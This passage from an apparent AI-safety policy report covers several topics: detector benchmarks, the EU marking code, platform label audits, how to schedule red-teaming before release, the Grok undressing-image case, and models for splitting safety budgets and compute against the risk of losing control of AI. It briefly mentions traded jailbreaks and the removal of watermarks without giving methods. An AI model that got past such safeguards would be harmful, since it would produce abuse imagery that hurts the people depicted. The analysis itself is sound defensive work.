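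High scores on existing collections may also be a poor guide to how well detectors catch the fakes that journalists have to check. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared. Ten specialised image detectors caught 28 per cent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the real photographs. One detector's accuracy, with real and fake pictures weighted equally, averaged 95 per cent on eight older collections but was 61 per cent on this one.

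General-purpose chat models did better, catching 52 per cent on average with 6 per cent false positives. They can use information about events as well as traces in the picture. One correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. But some of their success depended on the surrounding post. When the researchers cropped 126 of the pictures to remove captions and other clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's true positive rate on them fell from 62 to 34 per cent.

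Yu and colleagues could include only fakes that somebody had already exposed, and a chat model may recognise a famous one. Detectors could therefore do worse on fakes that nobody has noticed yet.

| Detector and test | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct alarms if 1% of items are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID watermark after ordinary edits (*SynthID-Image*) | 99.98% | about 0.1% | 91%, if 1% carry the mark |
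| Best retrained detector, familiar generators (Ding and colleagues) | 87.3% | 10.3% | 8% |
| The same detector on another collection (Ding and colleagues) | 84.0% | 47.4% | 2% |
| Ten image detectors, circulating fakes (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, circulating fakes (Yu and colleagues) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 28% |

The watermark is far more reliable than the other methods in the table, but it only works on pictures that carry it. Inference can be used on the rest, and it may give a useful clue to a person who already suspects a picture, but it isn't accurate enough to label a whole feed automatically. All these tests used still images, so they are poor evidence about cloned voices or fake bank emails.

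### What the EU Code asks developers to prove

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* similarly treats inference from content, which it calls "forensic detection", as optional and too immature to meet the law's requirements. Commitment 3 sets four quality requirements for marks and their detectors, and a developer has to meet them with its whole system, not with each mark separately.

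Effectiveness means that people can get a detection result and understand it. The Code sets no numerical test for effectiveness, but developers may test their detector on a panel of users. Reliability means low error rates on unaltered content, with results covering items of different lengths, sizes and subjects. The test must include material that the developer's system did not make and should, as far as possible, exclude anything used in training.

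Robustness covers ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing and filming a screen. Developers also have to assess plausible attempts to remove, copy or alter a mark. For interoperability, they must already use established metadata standards and publish instructions for accessing their other detectors. Several companies could meet the February 2027 deadline for watermarks by building a joint detector that others can join.

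Commitment 4 requires developers to test their marks and detectors before release and regularly afterwards, in realistic conditions, and to correct any confirmed shortcomings. They must also train relevant staff and keep an up-to-date account of how they comply. If regulators make a reasoned request, developers must give them that account and access to the detector. A small company that uses another firm's watermark can rely on that firm's test results, but it remains responsible for complying.

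Neither commitment sets a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the Code accepts developers' internal benchmarks and industry best practice, and involving outside experts is optional. This is a reasonable stopgap, since regulators can't require a benchmark that doesn't exist. But two developers could both report 99 per cent reliability after testing with different edits and different false positive rates, so their figures, like attack success rates, wouldn't be comparable. Publishing the false positive rate and the list of edits would take a developer little effort. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, which is slow for a field where a detector can be out of date within months.

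### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

A reliable mark helps most viewers only if a platform reads it and displays a label. In Indicator's first audit, published in October 2025, five large platforms correctly labelled only 169 of 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos. A second audit of more than 200 items, in March 2026, again found gaps in labelling. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

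Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test on 21 September 2026, after the EU's marking rules had taken effect. Platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads within 24 hours:

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

The overall rate of 61 per cent is well above Indicator's 33 per cent a year earlier, but the tests used different tools and platforms, so only part of the difference may be real progress. TikTok and YouTube have little excuse for missing OpenAI files that carried both signed metadata and a watermark, and YouTube had labelled all of OpenAI's content in March.

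The same team also looked at what people post. From 10,722 posts, most of which they found by searching for terms such as "flood" and "war", they checked 500 by hand. Among the posts from those searches, they identified 43 realistic deepfakes, and only 14 had a platform label. With so few cases, the share of similar deepfakes that carry a label could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The reviewers counted only posts with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

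Nobody knows whether the 29 unlabelled deepfakes ever had a mark, so that result doesn't show how often platforms ignored one. The upload test is better evidence of the platforms' own failings. Some labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, 40 per cent of labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

Experiments have found mixed effects when people do see a label. Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study in which labels on AI-manipulated media reduced belief in the claims. Words such as "manipulated" or "false" had more effect than labels that only described how the item was made. This makes sense because "made with AI" is equally true of a fabricated flood scene and an honest illustration of flood risk.

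Rijsbosch and colleagues review a larger group of studies. Several found that labels help people recognise AI content and can help counter misinformation. Others found that labelled material can still influence people, and that a label can make them doubt a true claim illustrated with AI. Labels can also make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label, presumably because they take the missing label to mean that someone has checked it.

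People also tend to engage less with labelled posts. That may slow the spread of fakes, but it gives honest creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. The review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't show whether labels do more good than harm.

The answer depends heavily on how many fakes get a label. If a label lowers belief in a fake by d points, and its absence raises belief in an unlabelled fake by r points, then:

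average fall in belief = labelled share × d − unlabelled share × r

When platforms label a third of fakes, d has to be more than twice r for labels to help. At the 61 per cent in the upload test, labels help if d is more than about two-thirds of r. These are only break-even points, and they ignore the damage to true claims, but they show why labelling more fakes may do more good than redesigning the label.

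### Useful safeguard or false confidence

The best argument for imperfect marking is that most people who post AI content probably don't try to hide it. Marking their content costs almost nothing, causes few false alarms, and gives platforms far better evidence than they could infer from the content itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on about 9 per cent of the posts from their searches on sensitive subjects, so marking already informs people on a large scale. Those labels help the voters who see them, even if a foreign intelligence service can avoid being labelled.

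Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, stresses that hostile states can ignore the law, and that it barely reaches people who run modified models on private computers. Marks can also create false confidence, leading people to trust a fake because it has no mark or to dismiss honest work because it has one. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude to clean up or translate a statement its own staff wrote. People whose work is wrongly labelled often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal when they mislabelled human work as AI-made.

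The case for marking is stronger, because most of these mistakes come from how companies present results, which they can change. A detector should report "no mark found", never "authentic". A label should distinguish a picture AI generated from one it retouched, and anyone whose work a platform labels by mistake should be able to appeal.

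## The order of safety work from training data to release

Developers have to plan the order of safeguards as well as choose among them, because some are easy to add late and others are almost impossible. A training-data filter can help only models that have not yet been trained, and a watermark can identify only content generated after the developer turns on watermarking.

### Which safeguard belongs to which stage

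NIST places the techniques in its report along the lifecycle from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST groups building a model with checking it. Developers usually schedule training, system building and testing separately, so this table splits them:

| Stage | NIST's name for it | Safety work | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data and input | Filter the training data; set aside material for building and testing classifiers and detectors | The model has not learned from the data yet |
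| Training | AI model | Train refusals; red-team early versions | Engineers can still change the training plan |
| System building | AI model | Add prompt and output checks, watermarks and signed metadata | These need a model that produces output |
| Testing | AI model | Red-team the near-final product, fix it and retest it; test the marks | The results describe what users will get |
| Staged release | Task and output | Limit access; collect reports of wrongful blocks and missed abuse | Mistakes reach fewer people |
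| Monitoring | Application context | Track abuse, act against accounts, update the safeguards | Users and attackers change their behaviour |

NIST's final stage concerns the people a system affects. Developers share their test results with users and civil society groups, who may notice harms the company missed.

Setting aside test material is probably the easiest of these jobs to forget. To measure how often its detector flags real photographs, a developer needs photographs that the detector wasn't trained on. If the developer uses its whole collection for training, it will have to gather new photographs later, when it has less time.

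The framework also warns that a risk can look different at different stages. In a laboratory, an image editor alters only the photographs that testers give it. If the company then adds the editor to a social network, users can alter a photograph of almost anyone who posts there.

### What has to wait for what

Developers save a lot of time by filtering data before training rather than after it. If a filter takes a hundredth of a second per picture, a collection of two billion pictures takes 20 million seconds of processing, or a little over two days on 100 processors. If the developer finds out after training that the filter missed a whole category, it has to filter again, retrain the model and repeat the later tests, which can delay the launch by months.

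Engineers can't finish an output classifier until the new model can generate pictures. They can start training the classifier on photographs and on the previous model's pictures, but they need samples from the new model to choose the score at which it blocks a picture. Suppose the existing threshold wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the old model's harmless pictures but 3 per cent of the new model's, because the new model draws skin more realistically and its beach scenes get higher scores. A service that makes a million harmless pictures a day would wrongly block 20,000 more of them.

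The software also has to add the watermark before it signs the file's C2PA record. The record contains a hash of the finished file, and a watermark changes the pixels, so adding it after signing would make the record fail its check.

Late changes to the model cause the most trouble, because a red-team result applies only to the version that testers attacked. A new block-list entry affects only the prompts that contain it, and testers can recheck it in an afternoon, but a new system prompt can alter the answer to any request. Further training can change the model's behaviour on subjects the training did not target, and can weaken a watermark that the model adds during generation. After retraining, a developer should treat the model's earlier attack success rates as out of date and rerun at least every attack that has ever worked.

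### A seven-week plan with a four-week deadline

In a hypothetical schedule, a developer is adding photo editing to its image tool. Testers spend three weeks trying to produce prohibited edits, such as undressed pictures of colleagues. Engineers then take two weeks to fix what the testers found, and the testers take two more to check the fixes. A separate team tests the watermark during the first four weeks. The earliest launch date is the end of week seven, and faster watermark tests would not bring it forward.

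The testers find 20 serious weaknesses: ten in the first week, six in the second and four in the third. Engineers can fix ten a week and testers can recheck ten a week, but one fix in five doesn't work. Then a competitor announces a similar feature, and management wants to launch in four weeks.

| Plan | Found | Fixes attempted | Fixes retested | Weaknesses left that the developer knows about | Weaknesses left that it doesn't know about |
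|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks: test 3, fix 2, retest 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Four weeks: test 3, fix 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Four weeks: test 2, fix 1, retest 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Four weeks: test 3, fix from week 2, retest in week 4 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Dropping the retest and half the fixing time leaves 12 weaknesses instead of four. Shortening every step also leaves 12, but the developer does not know about four of them instead of two. On these figures, keeping the full first round and skipping the retest is better, unless more than two in five fixes fail.

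Starting the fixes in week two works best, because engineers don't have to wait for the testers to finish. Testing and fixing then require separate people, which is one reason to adopt NIST's suggestion of pairing red teams with "blue teams" that build defences. But this schedule suits only small fixes, such as changes to a block list or a classifier. If a fix requires retraining, the testers will spend week three attacking a different model from the one they attacked in week one.

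If people use each of the 12 remaining weaknesses 50 times a day, they will make 12,600 abusive pictures in the three weeks that the company gained by launching early. Managers may be reassured that the watermark tests will still finish on time, but a watermark does very little to help the colleague in the picture.

A release gate can help by holding back one feature without delaying the rest of the product. The developer could decide in week one, before anyone knows the results, that photo editing will stay off while any known prompt can still make the tool undress a real person. The rest of the image tool could then launch in week four. Photo editing would still fail the gate in week seven because four known weaknesses would remain, so the developer would need another round of fixes.

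### Grok's image editor

Grok's restrictions came after launch. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Users could ask its account on X, Musk's social network, to alter a photograph, and the account would post the result publicly.

Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the launch date as 29 December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs.

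*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, gave the first large count of these images. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to classify whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

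The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, which suggests that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in that period. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, and the CCDH estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images.

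The two percentages differ partly because CCDH counted men and children as well as women. Its definition of a sexualised image included people in underwear or swimwear. Both methods relied on what a picture showed, so neither could show whether the person had agreed to it. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images in the sample, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

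Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least 23,000" CSAM images. This wording overstates the evidence, because the figure is an estimate and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition. However, both counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X and exclude anything users made privately in its app or on its website.

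Ofcom (2026) reports that it contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On 14 January X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users.

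The final restriction came 16 days after launch. The New York Times estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day before the first restriction, so even a short delay mattered. The new rule also had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its app and website still produced sexual content. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, people could still open some images through their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

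The investigations have moved much more slowly. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal case on 26 January. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the British case concerns the social network and not the company that built the model. Later that month Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts it controlled.

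Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no finding on whether X broke the law. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The same day, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok had continued to make sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. The article does not date those tests.

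On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Both states say the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court accepts that argument, a developer in Oregon could be liable for launching without adequate safeguards, even if it never made a false promise. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, ten times the amount Virginia is seeking. Neither court has ruled, and the EU case was also undecided in early December.

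### What is known about Grok's testing before launch

Neither the regulators' updates nor the coverage of the lawsuits shows whether xAI red-teamed the photo editor, how long any testing lasted, or whether anyone set conditions for its release. Public evidence about the company's preparation is indirect. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

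Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. If so, a longer red-team exercise might have changed nothing, because the companies wanted a permissive product.

The company rejects that account. In a statement quoted by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it says "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it acted promptly to tighten its protections. Many of the requests in January were plain instructions to remove someone's clothes or put them in a bikini, although some users did trade jailbreaks. Any competent tester would have tried such plain requests early, so either nobody ran that test or the result did not stop the launch.

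British and EU law may already have required a form of release gate, in which a company assesses risks before launch. Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service. The Commission is investigating whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features, according to IT-Online. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce existing rules vigorously. This doubt is reasonable, because a duty to assess risks has little effect if a company can ignore it for a year without a ruling.

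### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model's hacking ability had increased sharply. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their own software.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with classifiers that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had chosen who could use Mythos Preview, so it had less need there for a classifier that could tell an attacker from a defender asking the same question. Because anyone could use Fable 5, its safeguards had to screen the requests themselves.

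The two months between the releases gave some defenders a head start, but were less useful as a trial of Fable 5's public safeguards, because organisations protecting their own software do not behave like people trying to get past a filter. When Fable 5 went offline in June because of a reported jailbreak, Anthropic could retrain a classifier and bring the model back because it hosted the model itself.

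Anthropic also staged Fable 5's biology safeguards, starting strict and loosening them once it had a better classifier. The strict safeguards inconvenienced researchers, but they can ask a wrongly refused question again later. X started with a permissive image editor and tightened it after the abuse, which did not undo the harm to the people in those pictures.

### How long developers test

Evidence about testing time at other companies is limited and mostly comes from people who spoke to reporters. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

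Both accounts could be true. Automated tools can now make thousands of attack attempts in an afternoon, so a week of testing covers more than it did in 2023. Automation saves less time for specialists who have to think of new kinds of misuse, or for engineers who have to retrain a model. The number of weeks alone is therefore a poor measure of quality. A developer could instead report how long it allowed for fixes and whether it retested the version it released.

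OpenAI's delay of parts of the Astra release is more encouraging, although that risk was severe enough to fall under the company's framework.

### Adding safeguards after release

Text watermarks are among the easiest safeguards to add late, because a method such as Google's SynthID-Text changes how software picks words without changing the model itself. Anthropic includes a watermark in every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 and has been adding one to earlier models, including Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. If its watermark works like Google's, it did not have to retrain those earlier models.

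On six of the older models to which Anthropic added the watermark late, text may not reliably carry it if a customer changes any of three settings that control how the software chooses among likely words. One of these is temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. Anthropic lists no such exception for its newer models. Text that an older model wrote before Anthropic added the watermark stays unmarked, so the model's output will remain a mix of marked and unmarked text.

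Developers can update prompt checks, output classifiers and account rules on a hosted service at any time, but adding a training-data filter means training a new model. When time is short, it makes sense to finish the work that the developer cannot change later and postpone the rest. Safeguards against irreversible harm are an exception. X could quickly add a ban on editing photographs to undress people once it decided to, but the ban would have had to be in place on the first day to protect the people whose photographs users altered in the first two weeks.

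### Early safeguards or learning from release

The argument for staged release is that testers cannot predict everything users will do. Releasing first to a small group of customers will show which harmless requests a classifier blocks, which instructions confuse people and which kinds of fraud are common. Without that evidence, a developer may make its early safeguards too strict, as Anthropic did with biology, or aim them at the wrong harms.

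Staged release fails when the first users don't resemble the later ones. In a trial of a photo editor, 200 designers under contract might make 50,000 edits without using it to undress anyone in a photo. That would be good evidence of how designers use the editor but very poor evidence of how anonymous users of a social network would. Staged release also fails when a single mistake is irreversible, or when the developer publishes the model for download, because it cannot then take the model back.

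Limiting the number of users or requests reduces the scale of a failure but does not make the product safer. If X had capped Grok at twice its earlier volume, the account would have posted about 620,000 images in those nine days instead of 4.4 million. If 41 per cent were still sexualised images of women, it would have posted more than 250,000 of those.

A staged release also needs someone who looks at the results and has the authority to stop it. X was watching its traffic, and on 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images. At the rate the New York Times found, a reviewer who looked at 20 random Grok pictures would almost certainly have seen a sexualised image of a woman (the chance of seeing none was less than 1 in 30,000). Sexualised images of children were rarer, at about one in 200. A reviewer would have needed to look at about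 600 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, which a company of any size can do in a day.

Early safeguards also cover only the harms that developers anticipated, and determined users will eventually get round many of them. But digitally undressing real people in images was a well-known form of abuse long before December 2025, and victims cannot take the pictures back. Developers should block it before anyone uses the model, and test that block on the version they release. For fake bank emails, where banks can reverse some losses and fraudsters keep changing their methods, a developer will learn more from a limited release with close monitoring than from another month of testing.

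## Dividing a limited safety budget

After ranking its risks and scheduling its safeguards, a developer must still decide how much money, staff time and computing power to spend on each risk. The largest risk doesn't necessarily warrant the most spending, because its size doesn't show how much another million dollars would reduce it.

A hypothetical developer expects its products to cause losses of $100 million a year by helping people build weapons and $40 million a year through fake bank emails. Weapons misuse is hard to reduce, so the first $1 million spent on it would prevent about $9.5 million in losses. The same money would prevent about $16 million in fraud losses, so the developer should spend on fraud first. But the easiest improvements soon run out, and after the developer has spent $2 million on fraud, another $1 million would prevent only about $6 million in fraud losses and would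 do more good if spent on weapons misuse.

### A rule for the next dollar

A simple model turns this reasoning into a rule. The developer divides its budget to make the total remaining loss as small as possible:

minimise Σ Lᵢ exp(−kᵢxᵢ), where Σ xᵢ = B and no xᵢ is negative

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lᵢ | Expected yearly loss from risk i before any of this spending |
| xᵢ | Amount spent on risk i |
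| kᵢ | Response rate: how quickly spending reduces the loss from risk i |
| B | Total budget |
| Σ | Sum over all the risks |

The term exp(−kᵢxᵢ) is the share of the loss that remains after the spending. Each unit of money removes about 10 per cent of the remaining loss if the response rate is 0.1, and about 39 per cent if it is 0.5. The total is the residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains after safeguards are in place.

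Differentiating one term gives the marginal return, the loss that the next small amount of money would prevent:

marginal return on risk i = kᵢLᵢ exp(−kᵢxᵢ)

Suppose the next dollar would prevent $6 of loss from fraud but only $4 from weapons. Moving a dollar from weapons to fraud would then reduce the total loss by $2, so the developer has not yet found the best split. As it keeps moving money, the return on fraud falls and the return on weapons rises, until the two are equal. At the best split, every risk that receives money therefore has the same marginal return, called λ here:

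kᵢLᵢ exp(−kᵢxᵢ) = λ, which gives xᵢ = (1/kᵢ) ln(kᵢLᵢ/λ)

The developer chooses λ so that the amounts add up to B. A risk gets nothing if even its first dollar would return no more than λ.

### Three risks and $10 million

The invented case now includes a third risk, an image tool that undresses people in photographs, with a yearly loss of $10 million. The response rates are 0.1 for weapons and 0.5 for both fraud and the image tool. The developer has $10 million to spend, and losses would total $150 million if it spent nothing.

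| Split ($ million) | Weapons | Fraud | Image tool | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the largest risk | 10 | 0 | 0 | 86.8 |
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 81.1 |
| In proportion to the losses | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 69.1 |
| Best split | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 68.5 |
| Best split with at least 3 on the image tool | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3 | 77.4 |

The best split still gives most of the money to weapons, because the loss there is very large and reducing it is worthwhile even though it falls slowly as spending rises. Spending the whole budget on weapons leaves total losses $18 million higher than under the best split, because the last few million dollars do much less against weapons than they would against fraud.

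Dividing the money in proportion to the losses does almost as well as the best split, but only because of these particular response rates. If the response rate for weapons were 0.01, the proportional split would leave $111.3 million of loss, compared with $103.2 million under the best split. The best split would then put less than $1 million into weapons, even though weapons would still be by far the largest risk.

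λ is about 4.9 at the original best split, so another $1 million would prevent nearly $5 million of loss. A developer that cared about everyone's losses as much as its own would increase the budget.

### What the model leaves out

The inputs are imprecise because expert ratings of severe risks vary widely and red-team scores contain measurement errors. Some mistakes in the inputs add little to the loss. If the developer assumes a response rate of 0.1 for weapons and the true rate is 0.05, its chosen split leaves a loss of $89.5 million, compared with $88.8 million for the best split. Both are well above the $68.5 million the developer forecast. If the true rate is 0.01, assuming 0.1 adds more than $9 million to the loss. It therefore makes sense to spend some of the budget testing whether a safeguard works at all before trying to estimate its effect precisely.

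Another simplification in the model is that each dollar reduces only one risk. A system that spots people who return under new accounts after a ban could help against all three risks. If its response rate were 0.1 for each, the first dollar would prevent a total of about $15 of loss. A team that counted only the benefit to its own risk would undervalue the system, so somebody has to add up the benefits across teams.

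The model also ignores fixed costs. A developer has to collect examples, label them and train a classifier before it can block any requests, so the first dollar usually buys nothing, even though the model's curve is steepest there. The best split gives the image tool about $42,000, which may not be enough for this work. In this case, the developer could spend the $42,000 elsewhere with almost no effect on the total. With larger sums, it has to compare complete projects and either fund each one properly or leave it out.

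The model's most serious omission is the developer's duty to the people it could harm. Under the model, a developer would give up protecting the colleague whose photograph someone turns into a fake nude if doing so reduced bank fraud slightly more. Most people would rightly object, because the colleague gains nothing from the fraud prevention and never agreed to the exchange. A developer can treat this duty as a minimum to meet before optimising the rest.

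A legal minimum has a similar effect. Requiring the developer to spend $3 million on the image tool raises the remaining loss from $68.5 million to $77.4 million. The requirement may still be justified, because the $10 million estimate of the image tool's harm may be a poor measure of humiliation and fear. If the true loss were about $56 million, $3 million would be the best amount to spend. The increase also assumes that the $3 million is taken from the other risks. If the developer adds it to the budget instead, the remaining loss falls to $60.8 million.

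### Choosing which tests to repeat

The same reasoning applies within a testing programme, where attempts are limited. Most benchmarks run every scenario equally often. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tests moving attempts towards the scenarios where failures are likely and serious.

They used 70 airline customer-service scenarios from τ-bench, a public benchmark for AI agents. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer in 824 recorded trials, with between 6 and 17 trials per scenario. The agent never failed in 24 scenarios, or 34 per cent. The researchers gave each scenario a fixed impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. They then compared six strategies using the recorded trials and repeated the comparison with 30 different shuffles.

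One of these methods, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario. Before each trial, it draws a rate at random from each range, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the scenario with the highest result. A scenario with few trials has a wide range, so its draw will occasionally be high enough for it to be run again. The contextual version also predicts failures from features known in advance, such as whether a task involves a payment.

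| Strategy | Next trial | Score at 50 trials (best possible = 100%) | Budget spent on scenarios that never fail, 50 trials | Same, 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Each scenario in turn | 24.9% | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| Random | Any scenario | 23.9% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| Failure rate | Usually the highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Risk-aware | Usually the highest failure rate times impact | 82.1% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
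| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw times impact | 81.8% | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| Thompson sampling with context | The same, with predictions from task features | 86.1% | 2.8% | 23.4% |

The score adds up the impact of every failure found. With 50 trials, the best strategy scored about three and a half times as much as uniform testing. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, because the adaptive strategies used up the recorded trials of the failing scenarios and then had to test safe ones. The simple risk-aware rule achieved most of the gain at 50 trials, so a small developer could benefit without advanced statistics.

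These results may not apply to red-teaming a well-protected product. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury describe failures as rare, but their cost figures imply that about four in ten randomly chosen trials failed. A red team that finds a failure in 1 per cent of its attempts would need about 100 attempts on average to find the first one, twice the budget used for the headline result. The study also covers only one kind of task, and its impact scores follow a fixed rule that could miss a new type of harm.

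The study's scoring method is another weakness. Every failed trial counts in full, so a strategy gets as much credit for the tenth failure in one scenario as for the first failure in a new one. An engineer would usually prefer to find the failure in the new scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

They also warn against treating a scenario as safe after only a few trials. Scenarios had about 12 trials on average, and a scenario that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 54 per cent chance of showing no failures in 12 trials. A developer using this approach should reserve some attempts for scenarios that appear safe. As with any red-team score, the developer should not present the resulting failure rate as an estimate for the whole product.

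### A model of frontier computing power

At the largest developers, safety research competes for computing power with research into more capable models and with paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether additional computing power for safety research should come from capabilities research or from customers.

The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The danger modelled is a permanent loss of human control over AI, so the results don't apply to fake emails or intimate images. At the start, capability research gets 50 per cent of computing power, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. Total computing power doubles every six months.

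Gan's central risk figure, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by exp(−S), much as spending reduces losses in the simpler model above. Half of the initial learning would happen without any computing power set aside for safety, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Raising that share from 5 to 14.8 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about 36 per cent.

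A regulator in the model limits how much service customers lose, to 11.5 per cent of what they would otherwise have received during the period. It also allows no stage of progress to arrive more than 12 months late. Within those limits, the model gives these results:

| Allocation | Chance of catastrophe in the model |
|---|---|
| Research 50%, safety 5%, customers 45% | 75.0% |
| Research 50%, safety 14.8%, customers 35.2% | 57.7% |
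| Research 50%, with safety's extra share concentrated early | 51.0% |
| Research 40.7%, safety 14.3%, customers 45%, if customers can't use more | 54.8% |

Concentrating safety work early helps because knowledge gained in the first month reduces danger in every later month. The developer also has less computing power and weaker models at the start, so customers lose less when it diverts a given share of that computing power to safety work.

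Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends on how much of the research share customers could use once the period ends and research no longer needs it. If they could use the freed capacity immediately, slowing research would make them wait for a large improvement, and they would lose less by giving up some service now. If they couldn't use it, slowing research would do them little harm. In the baseline, the better choice switches from research to customers when customers can use 63.5 per cent of all computing power after the period ends.

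Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the choice between capability research and customer service as the source of computing power for safety. If research starts with more than 63.5 per cent of computing power, taking it from research sacrifices less, regardless of what customers can use later. That threshold ranges from 43 to 240 per cent depending on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, and a threshold above 100 per cent means that research should always contribute. The initial risk figure affects the danger but not which source should give up computing power. If the initial risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the early-safety allocation lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 14 per cent.

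The model helps show which facts matter, but its percentages are not forecasts. Gan calls it a conditional scenario with assumed danger functions, in which one developer follows the rules and rivals don't respond. Its most practical result is that fixing the shares in advance did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than choosing them with full knowledge of how safety research works, across ten versions in which safety research doesn't also make AI more capable. When safety research did speed up capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points. On these results, a developer has little reason to wait for better evidence before committing computing power to safety, but it should check whether the work it counts as safety is also speeding up its next model.

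### What developers disclose

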